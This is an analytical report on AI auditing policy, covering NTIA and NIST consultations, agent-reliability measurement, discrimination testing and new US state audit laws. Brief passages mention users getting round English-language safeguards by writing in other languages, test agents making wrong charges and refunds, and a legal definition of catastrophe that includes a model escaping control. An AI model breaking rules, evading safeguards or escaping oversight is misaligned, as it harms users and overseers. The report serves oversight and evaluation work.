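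Whether that cost is too high depends on the firm's revenue. A $500,000 audit would take 10% of annual revenue at a firm that earns $5 million, but 0.05% at one that earns $1 billion. Cost is therefore a much stronger reason to exempt small firms, or give them simpler audits, than to exempt the largest developers. One group of respondents made a similar point in 2023, calling audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system.

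Hugging Face said audits are expensive because they require technical, legal and social expertise, the creation and labelling of data, and computing power. Respondents suggested that costs could be reduced if a central board wrote standards once for everybody, auditors built on a company's internal checks, and software let auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. NTIA concluded that the costs were manageable.

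#### Trade secrets

The HR Policy Association warned that outside audits might violate intellectual property rights. Anthropic shared some of this concern and added that leaked details could help hostile states or reveal weaknesses to attackers. It thought strict security rules for auditors could reduce these risks.

This is no longer much of a reason to keep auditors out, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both now admitted outside assessors. The companies evidently think they can manage the risk, at least with assessors they have accepted, but a law might require them to admit assessors they trust less. Secrecy is now mainly an obstacle to publishing the evidence, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report.

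#### Self-assessment and voluntary rules

The Business Roundtable's preference for self-assessment has some practical support. Companies know their own systems best, and in 2024 NTIA still considered internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. BSA, a software trade association, supported compulsory internal impact assessments but warned that making companies publish them would make them less thorough, because staff would avoid writing down problems. NTIA took this concern seriously in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). But if companies need privacy to assess themselves candidly, the public needs another source of information, so BSA's argument makes outside audits more useful. IEEE, an engineering body, took the opposing view that developers have a clear conflict of interest when they certify their own software.

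Opponents of required audits also argue that voluntary rules adapt faster than laws. When NTIA published its report, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that businesses should be hiring AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she called voluntary frameworks "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective". In 2026 companies used the freedom of voluntary arrangements both to weaken safety commitments and to admit embedded assessors. A company can withdraw a voluntary arrangement just when outsiders most need it, and none of the opponents really addresses this problem.

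### GovAI's plan for foundation models

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, limited its reply to foundation models, the large models on which developers build chatbots and many other products. In *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) agreed with the opponents that there were too few qualified auditors, that outsiders often had too little access, and that nobody had established evaluation criteria. They thought the government should work on these problems immediately and require audits "soon" afterwards, though they gave no date.

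The immediate work included supporting standards, funding privacy tools and creating a secure research API that gives researchers different levels of access. In the next stage, developers would have to commission third-party audits of their models and governance, before and after deployment. The government could also block the deployment of sufficiently harmful models or pause their training.

Thornton and colleagues wanted every audit of a foundation model to cover at least dangerous capabilities, truthfulness and alignment (how far the model acts as its users and developers intend). Auditors would use benchmarks where good ones existed and otherwise try to provoke harmful behaviour. They would also do open-ended research, since there might be problems nobody had thought to look for.

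To keep audits independent, the plan would not give AI companies exclusive control over when an audit starts, who does it, what it covers, or what the auditor sees and publishes. Several auditors might examine the same company so that others could compare their findings. Thornton and colleagues gave the example of France, where two firms jointly audit a listed company's accounts and must report any disagreement. OpenAI's arrangements with its embedded assessors fall well short of what the plan proposed.

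To show support for their proposals, Thornton and colleagues cited a survey of experts from leading AI companies, academia and government. In it, 98% supported third-party audits of models and 84% supported giving outside researchers API access. But Schuett worked on both the survey and the reply to NTIA, and people who specialise in AI governance probably favour audits more than others in the field do. An expert can also think that companies should commission audits without wanting a law that requires them. Even so, the survey is notable for including people at AI companies, when TechNet was telling NTIA that a requirement would be premature.

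### What NTIA recommended

Ellen Goodman was the principal author of NTIA's final report, published in March 2024. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, describes accountability as a chain. Companies disclose information and give access, evaluators use these to examine the system, and regulators, courts and customers act on the results. The eight recommendations fall into three groups:

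- **Guidance:** guidelines for audits and auditors, standard disclosures, and work on who is liable for harm
- **Support:** money, staff, data and computing power for independent evaluation, and research into better tests
- **Requirements:** independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, more federal capacity to deal with risks that cut across industries, and conditions in government contracts and grants

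The report sided with the supporters of compulsory audits, but only for some high-risk systems. Federal agencies would decide which systems these were, using existing or new powers. Some systems would need evaluation before release and regularly afterwards. The government might also keep public registers of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and completed audits.

Goodman conceded that requiring audits for all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible, because the people and methods were not ready. The report allowed for a delay before requirements took effect, but argued that the requirements would help the field mature. This is plausible, since few people will train as AI auditors or invest in methods until somebody has to buy audits. But a new market could fill up with cheap, superficial work. Anthropic and GovAI also wanted auditing capacity to be built before audits became mandatory,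 so there was more agreement about the sequence than the public argument suggested. The harder disagreement was with groups such as the Business Roundtable, which wanted companies to keep assessing themselves.

Goodman also drew on respondents' comparisons with other fields. Several pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews most high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. Some respondents thought existing cybersecurity practices already covered AI, some wanted to extend them, and others thought they were a poor model. Goodman favoured extending them and recommended that future federal policy should not depend entirely on voluntary good practice.

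NTIA listed questions for an audit to answer, including whether the system suits its purpose, whether the data behind it is adequate, and whether someone outside the development team has the power to review it. Many of these questions require judgement, but ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria for AI, thought audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. NTIA accepted that auditors may have to weigh many factors until agreed standards exist, and wanted them to disclose their scope and methods so readers can judge the result.

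The report's recommendations were not binding. In a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications*, Werner (2024) noted that the Trump administration had taken a different direction on AI policy. The recommendations are therefore better evidence of the government's views in 2024 than of current federal policy.

### What an auditor needs before starting

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told NIST in February 2024 that requiring companies to hire auditors achieves little if they have kept no records and the available tests measure the wrong thing. NIST was asking at the time how to carry out its tasks under President Biden's executive order on AI. In its response, *NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024), CDT asked NIST to promote the records and measurements that external audits would depend on, but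 did not call for a general audit requirement.

CDT wanted developers to describe their training data, safeguards and evaluations in a standard format. Several companies may modify a model before it reaches a user, so each would need to record its own changes. CDT also distinguished these working records from public disclosures. A plain-language summary of training data may help the public but be of little use to an engineer. A regulator trying to establish who was responsible for a failure may find a detailed technical record useless.

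CDT asked developers to write down both the property they wanted to measure and the exact formula they used. To assess fairness, a developer might compare how often two groups receive a favourable outcome. An outsider reading the formula could see that it doesn't measure whether the system makes more mistakes about one group. CDT also recommended using several measures of the same property and checking that similar inputs produce similar results.

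CDT pointed out that most benchmarks were in English and that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in other languages using a machine translation of an English benchmark. Such a test can miss local knowledge and the way people write. CDT also cited research showing that users could get around some English-language safeguards by writing in another language, so a gap in testing one language can endanger users of every language. A law that required an audit without specifying languages would still allow such gaps.

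CDT also asked NIST to help public-interest groups take part in writing standards. Membership fees were one obstacle, and reading a single ISO standard could cost more than $200. Audits based on such standards will tend to reflect the priorities of those who could afford to help write them.

### Consultations by Ranking Digital Rights and the EU

Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology companies on human rights, held its own consultation in the summer of 2023, closing on 10 September. It asked what a company should have to disclose to earn a good score, not whether the law should require audits. Its *Call for Feedback* (2023) set out draft indicators for consumer services that generate text or still images, such as ChatGPT. The group also asked whether an ambitious company could meet each standard within two years.

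The auditing indicator covered whether a company conducted internal assessments, underwent independent third-party audits and published the results of each. For full credit, the audits had to address privacy, freedom of expression, access to information, discrimination, bias, security and the automated enforcement of policies. A company that covered only one of these areas could get partial credit. Third-party red teaming also counted as auditing.

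This made the indicator fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose a company that runs its own model examines only the model's security, both internally and through an outside red team, and publishes summaries of the results. If partial credit is worth half, the company would get half marks for each of the two assessments and full marks for the three disclosure questions, an average of 80%, although nobody had checked the model for bias or privacy problems. The indicators also relied on companies' own published policies and disclosures, and excluded journalists' accounts of what the companies did. A high score would therefore have shown that a company was open about its auditing, but not that its product was safe.

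The second version, Ranking Digital Rights' *Consultation Call Generative AI Accountability Indicators* (2023), was published by October and still promised a scorecard that autumn. The group later became part of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social issues. The Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the group's first evaluation of the largest technology platforms in three years, found that they were stagnating on human rights commitments and in some cases becoming less transparent. The Alliance's wider research, *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, found that 38% of major technology companies published AI principles, but none disclosed the results of their human rights impact assessments. These findings suggest that publicity alone has not persuaded companies to be more transparent.

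When the European Commission consulted on its code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2024, the EU had already passed the AI Act, so the Commission asked how developers should meet their legal duties. It received almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people joined the meetings that followed. The drafters published three drafts before the final code in July 2025.

Unlike NTIA's open questions, this process gave participants exact wording to argue about. They could compare each draft with the last and see whether a demand was still included. The process also favoured organisations that could keep specialists on the subject for months, and campaigners complained that the largest AI developers had separate workshops with the drafters. An old argument carried into the final code, which asks developers of the most capable models to use independent external evaluators but allows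 an exception if they search early and cannot find a qualified one.

### How far to trust the replies

NTIA's figures cover only those who chose to respond, so they can't show what share of companies, workers or chatbot users wanted compulsory audits. Trade associations employ people to watch for consultations, but someone harmed by an automated decision may never learn that one is open.

Well-funded organisations can also write longer and more technical replies, which are more useful to officials drafting a report. In NTIA's consultation, individuals sent nearly nine in ten of the comments, but most of the respondents named in its discussion of audits are organisations. A company's view can also be counted more than once, since the company may send its own comment and belong to several associations that send theirs. NTIA did not publish totals for and against requiring audits, and they would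 have been weak evidence of how much support the idea had.

A respondent's sector does not reliably predict its position. Imbue, an AI company, told NTIA that governments should not defer to industry on AI policy, while some of the industry's fiercest critics distrusted audits. An organisation's official position also reflects what it expects to gain from a rule. To find out how common support for compulsory audits is, a government would have to show a representative sample of the people affected a specific proposal and its likely cost, then ask whether they support it.

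## What respondents said about how to test

The argument over compulsory audits did not settle what an auditor should measure, and NIST has asked about this repeatedly since 2025. Its guidance is voluntary, so respondents were mostly trying to influence what testers regard as good practice.

### NIST's consultations

The first consultation was on an outline for a future international standard on testing. NIST released the outline on 29 July 2025, according to one of the replies, the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025). Four more consultations followed, the latest on a draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 December.

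| Document | Comment period | Subject or main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 29 July to 12 September 2025 | Structure and definitions; fit with existing standards and other industries' testing; anything not ready to standardise |
| AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | Which practices are useful, missing or still emerging; when benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods |
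| AI 200-2, on the TEVV-Athlon method | 7 August to 6 October 2026 | Definitions; flexibility; kinds of testing the method handles badly; usefulness for new kinds of AI |
| SP 2400-801, on uplift | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | How to measure how far AI helps people do a task |
| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | From 9 December 2026 | Successor to the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 |

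NIST's rules for publishing replies differed by document. Replies on the outline became part of the public record. NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, although the law might require it to disclose some. It said it might release comments on AI 200-2, and that its staff might use AI to help summarise them.

The known replies to AI 800-2 are those that respondents released themselves. They probably over-represent researchers and campaign groups, who want people to read their arguments. A company could have sent NIST detailed objections that the public has not seen.

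NIST's *Outline* (2025) was mainly an attempt to clarify terms. It distinguished verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A chatbot that recommends homes might meet its specification but fail validation at a housing agency that needs it to treat all buyers alike. NIST left most specific testing methods to an appendix because they were varied and some were immature.

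NIST planned to turn the outline into a "zero draft" and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. After that, NIST would have no more say over the text than a typical contributor.

### Princeton's case for measuring reliability

Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that AI 800-2 concentrated too much on accuracy, the share of tasks that a system gets right. They pointed out that in NIST's own risk framework, being "valid and reliable" is the foundation of trustworthy AI. They cited a study that used twelve measures of reliability and more than 500 benchmark runs to assess 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

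One of their examples is an AI agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 17% chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of succeeding five times in a row, so someone who used it once every working day would see at least one failure in most weeks.

An average over many tasks can hide this problem. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts at 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 70 tasks and fails the remaining 30, while the second has a 70% chance of success at every task. The first agent's owner can avoid giving it the 30 tasks it fails, but the second agent's owner can't predict which attempts will fail.

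The full study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), groups the twelve measures into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The first is consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the agent's success rate *p* on each task, calculate (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.16. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

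The researchers ran each task only five times, which makes an inconsistent agent look better than it is, because chance alone often produces four or five successes. The second agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, so auditors who use this measure should run more attempts or correct for the bias.

Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions change. To test this, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, when its stated confidence is 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time.

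The study's safety measure covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are. The researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. An agent that commits low-severity violations (0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes the most severe harm (1.0) in 1% of tasks. An auditor should therefore also report violations by severity, as the researchers did for one of their benchmarks.

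The version of the study published at the ICML conference in 2026 covers 15 models, some of them from mid-2026, and still finds only small gains in reliability over 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but hardly at all on GAIA, which tests general tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Most agents performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Recent models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

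This is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't infer reliability from accuracy, but the size of the gap is less certain. The study used only two benchmarks, and one of them, τ-bench, had 26 tasks left after the researchers excluded faulty ones. A language model judged the violations. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, so someone who cared mainly about well-calibrated confidence would see more progress.

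When a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct gets marked wrong and looks overconfident. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. They asked NIST to warn evaluators that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

Respondents also wanted NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They asked for evaluators to test reworded prompts, ask agents how confident they are, and report the worst failures as well as the average.

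Finally, respondents wanted evaluators to state whether a person will check the system's output before it takes effect. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds on its own. Nobody reviews a chatbot's reply before a teenager reads it. Even if each conversation had a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe conversation in 100 independent ones would be about 63%.

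### The civil-rights groups and their housing test

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups replied on the same day, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Signatories included EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Consumer Law Center. The Alliance led the effort, according to EPIC (2026).

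The Alliance had tried out NIST's draft by asking several language models to recommend homes to potential buyers. It looked for racial bias and "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. The Alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure. An evaluator who leaves discrimination out of the objectives can follow every later practice and still miss it. The letter doesn't report how often the models steered buyers, so it is mainly useful for its lessons about testing.

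Automated scoring missed some hallucinations, where a model makes something up, and some faults in the prompt templates. People found these by checking the raw data.

Another risk was that the company behind a judge model might withdraw it, and the evaluation would then stop working. The groups call this "endpoint volatility" and want evaluators to have a documented procedure for replacing the judge.

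A replacement can also change the results. Suppose the old judge flagged 5% of a chatbot's answers, including 2% of the good ones. A new judge that caught as many bad answers but wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones would flag about 6.9%. The chatbot would appear to have become worse even though it hadn't changed. To prevent this, evaluators could keep a set of answers that people have graded and run both judges on it before the old one becomes unavailable. They could also use a judge with downloadable weights and keep their own copy, which nobody can withdraw.

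The groups mainly asked for tests of two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means giving different outputs for identical inputs from people in different legally protected groups. An auditor could test for it by sending pairs of messages that differ only in the buyer's name. Disparate impact means worse outcomes for one group even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. For example, a chatbot might treat every matched pair alike but recommend homes near the buyer's current address, which would tend to preserve existing segregation. Matched pairs with the same address would not reveal this, so the auditor would also need to test a realistic range of buyers.

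The groups also wanted:

- benchmarks designed for housing, lending, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, child welfare and education
- results broken down by protected group
- monitoring after release
- human review, red teaming and field tests alongside automated benchmarks
- advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm

People can easily overlook the need to decide in advance what should happen after a bad result. If nobody has decided, the company can keep selling the product.

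In their letter, the groups wanted AI 800-2 to "require" certain steps and make others mandatory, but NIST can't do that with this document because it is voluntary. A regulator or government buyer could still make the same text binding by citing it in a rule or contract.

### What industry asked for

The replies to the 2025 outline came from a wider range of organisations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights submitted its *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) on behalf of a coalition of more than 240 national organisations. The American College of Radiology replied on behalf of a profession that already uses AI to read scans. Several industry groups wanted the standard to cover more about testing than NIST had proposed.

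TechNet (2025) wanted NIST to move red teaming from the appendix into the main text and treat it as a core step for high-risk systems. It also wanted guidance on "purple teaming", in which the people attacking a system work with its defenders to fix the weaknesses found. Its other requests included continuous monitoring after release, a library of precisely defined metrics, and a severity scale for flaws, modelled on the one used for software vulnerabilities. TechNet nevertheless welcomed NIST's decision not to prescribe particular methods.

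Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, made eight requests on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date, some in very similar words, so counting the two letters as independent opinions would be misleading.

In 2023, TechNet called mandatory independent audits premature. Its 2025 letter suggests that it objected more to compulsion and outside control than to thorough testing, although a trade association can more easily support a demanding standard when its members don't have to follow it.

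In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. As a contrast, it gave the example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are narrow enough for testers to specify what to check, unlike those of a general-purpose model. The Forum also wanted tests of "marginal risk", meaning the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. For biological risks, it wanted testers to consult specialists with laboratory experience, such as virologists.

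In its most useful point for auditors, the Forum asked NIST to clarify whether the outline would cover conformity assessment, the process of checking whether a product meets a standard. It thought the outline concentrated on tests that developers use while building and releasing a system. A developer may be satisfied with a rough test that finds faults to fix, but a certifier needs a pass mark and a result that another competent tester could reproduce. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) made a related request because certifiers, insurers and readers without technical training increasingly rely on evaluation results.

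Hugging Face (2025) wanted the standard to draw on measurement methods from the social sciences. For instance, evaluators could check whether a model still does well when they turn multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. Hugging Face also wanted examples of how to validate judge models, and rules for retiring benchmarks on which most systems score close to the maximum.

### Where the requests conflict

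The sharpest conflict is between publishing transcripts and keeping test questions secret. Princeton's researchers wanted NIST to call the release of transcripts a "prerequisite" for meaningful safety and compliance evaluation of agents. They had learned from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, which accuracy scores could not have shown. But a transcript contains the question and often a correct answer, so publishing it can spoil the test.

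Hugging Face cited an analysis which found that about 3% of benchmark questions could be retrieved from public sources, and that performance fell by 15% without this leakage. The drop presumably applies to the leaked questions, since 3% of a test would rarely change the total score that much. NIST has chosen secrecy for AITE, the evaluation programme that Kelley reported on in July 2026.

Hugging Face's suggestion of rotating benchmarks is a partial solution. An evaluator could replace a quarter of the questions every three months and publish the transcripts for the ones it retires. Each transcript would become public within about a year, and no question would be public while in use. Scores would be somewhat harder to compare over time, but three-quarters of the questions would carry over to each new round.

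Rabanser and colleagues propose benchmarks that can generate new versions of a task. These could also help, provided the evaluator changes the facts as well as the wording. Otherwise, a model could reuse an answer it had already seen.

Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Responding to another NIST draft, on documenting models and datasets, BSA (2025) asked for tiered disclosure and protection of proprietary information. Tiered disclosure could also work for transcripts, with auditors seeing more than the public. TechNet, by contrast, suggested that AI providers could share their test sets to build a common catalogue. That would help smaller firms, but developers could also train their models on the shared questions.

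Respondents also disagreed about how much choice to leave to companies. TechNet proposed that organisations select metrics from the library to suit their circumstances, risk tolerance and legal duties. The 18 groups wanted evaluators always to test for discrimination in areas that civil-rights law covers. The groups' position seems stronger, at least for those areas, because a property website, for example, has a legal duty not to steer buyers by race whether or not it chooses to measure steering.

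Cost limits how many of these requests one evaluator can meet. Princeton's protocol includes five ordinary runs and five reworded prompts for each task, plus tests with failing tools and changed formats. That makes at least a dozen runs per task, while many evaluators do only one. OpenAI and Google gave the researchers computing credits, which a small auditor might not get and might not want to accept from a company it audits.

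The civil-rights groups' requests would instead require spending on a wider range of users and situations. If an evaluator divided 1,000 independent answers equally among ten groups of users, the margin of error for each group would be about three times as large as for the whole. An auditor who can't afford both repeated runs and a wider range of users should choose according to the claim being tested. Repeated runs are more useful for testing whether an agent is dependable, and a wider range of users is more useful for testing whether it treats people equally.

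### What NIST has changed

It is difficult to trace any change in NIST's guidance to a particular reply. AI 800-2 still seems to have no final version to compare with the draft. In August 2026, a year after the consultation on the testing standard, NIST still listed that standard as a "draft outline", although its standard on documenting models and datasets had become an initial public draft. Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, said in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a 2026 slide deck, that the agency was working on concrete text based on its outlines and the feedback.

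Some of NIST's later work matches what respondents wanted, but this is weak evidence that their replies influenced it. In November 2026, NIST published a draft on uplift, which deals with a form of marginal risk, 14 months after the Frontier Model Forum asked for guidance on marginal risk. But NIST already expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation when it released AI 800-2 in January. AITE's exclusive test data addresses the leakage that worried Hugging Face, but leakage was a well-known problem before Hugging Face raised it.

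The Princeton study has had a clearer effect outside NIST. The July guide from the international network for AI measurement and evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover agents, but it lists the study among the sources to consult about them.

Once NIST finishes AI 800-2, readers will be able to check it against many of the requests, because the Princeton researchers and the 18 groups tied them to numbered practices. For example, readers can check whether Practice 1.1 includes discriminatory outputs among the worst-case behaviours to assess, and whether repeated runs are still optional in Practice 2.1. They will find it much harder to learn why NIST accepted or rejected a request unless NIST also publishes its responses to the comments.

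## Laws and pledges that now call for audits

NIST's testing guidance is voluntary. Until 2026, no American state required developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an outside audit, but Illinois will require one from 2028. Other governments have set rules for auditors, obtained pledges from companies or given themselves powers to inspect.

| Instrument | Who has to do what | Criterion | What becomes public | Date | Penalty |
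|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | The Act's section on safety frameworks, including the company's own framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | From 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the state | Independence and reporting rules for auditors | The register | From 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register |
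| California SB 813 | A state agency writes criteria for verification organisations | Not yet written | The criteria | By 1 January 2028 | Loss of designation |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies verification organisations | None | A report | Due 1 November 2026 | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies hire an external auditor | Undefined | Undefined | By 31 December 2026 | None |
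| EU code of practice | Signatories use external evaluators for the riskiest models | The code and the company's own risk limits | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Since August 2025 | None for leaving the code |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | The Act | No fixed rule | Since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Illinois: a yearly audit

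Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already had similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither state's law requires an audit.

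The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act limits the compliance audit to its section on frameworks and related disclosures. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

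The framework has to address ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them inside the company. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so the audit can only establish whether it followed its own policy, not whether that policy is adequate. The law may even encourage modest promises, since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

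The scope is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by a model without human oversight, or a model escaping control. An auditor would have no duty to check whether a chatbot gives teenagers self-harm instructions. As introduced, a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have made large chatbot providers publish child protection plans, but its synopsis mentions third-party audits only for large frontier developers.

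The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest, and the Act has no cooling-off period or rule about job offers. Auditors must list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although these don't yet exist for much of this work.

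Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company can make them read the material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not expressly entitle them to test models or interview staff. A good auditor would insist on both, and the first contracts will probably determine how much access companies accept as necessary.

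The audit report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

State officials can ask for access to the audit report, but the company can redact their copy too. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. As the Act stands, though, Illinois could be refused an unredacted report, as the House of Commons committee was when it asked Anthropic for METR's full findings.

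Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. The maximum for later violations is $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a trivial amount for the largest. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Companies only have to hire an auditor each year, starting in January 2028, so the first reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029.

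### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but doesn't require AI companies to hire them. Two complementary laws took this approach on 9 September 2026.

The first, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state starting in 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A campaign group's tests of ChatGPT's teen settings would probably fall outside this definition, as would METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

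The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those in Illinois and in some ways stricter than AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work for the client. Individual auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit, which would have disqualified the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic if that had been a covered audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.

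An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this rule, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job the day after the audit ends. This is a significant gap, because hoping for a job soon after the audit could influence an auditor's report as much as already having an offer.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but it may give accounting firms an advantage over specialist AI evaluators.

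Each audit report must describe gaps in the evidence and anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess. It goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it. The public register will show an auditor's certifications, the standards it applies and the laws under which it works, but auditors don't have to list their funders. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

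The second law, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It omits the new state commission and the two grades of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and one for best practice, that were in an earlier version considered by the California State Assembly. IVOs can charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, provided the fees don't depend on the result.

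The law expressly does not require a company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This seems a sensible balance, because full immunity would reward companies for finding the most lenient auditor.

Under the bill, the state will set criteria for assessors, and companies can ignore them. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, was therefore too generous when he claimed in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks".

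Virginia has gone less far. As introduced, HB 797 would have let the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law on 8 April 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for IVOs, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission must examine existing standards, how people judge whether safeguards work, other states' practices and the cost.

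One supporter, the Transparency Coalition, claims in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the commission must recommend licensing legislation, and it expects a bill in early 2027. The opening words of the act do not include that requirement. The study's budget was $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the price of the cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The legislature listed the report as pending, with a due date of 1 November 2026.

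### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It does not cover Microsoft or Amazon. The accord is voluntary, although *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it was called "morally binding" and that it leaves room for federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

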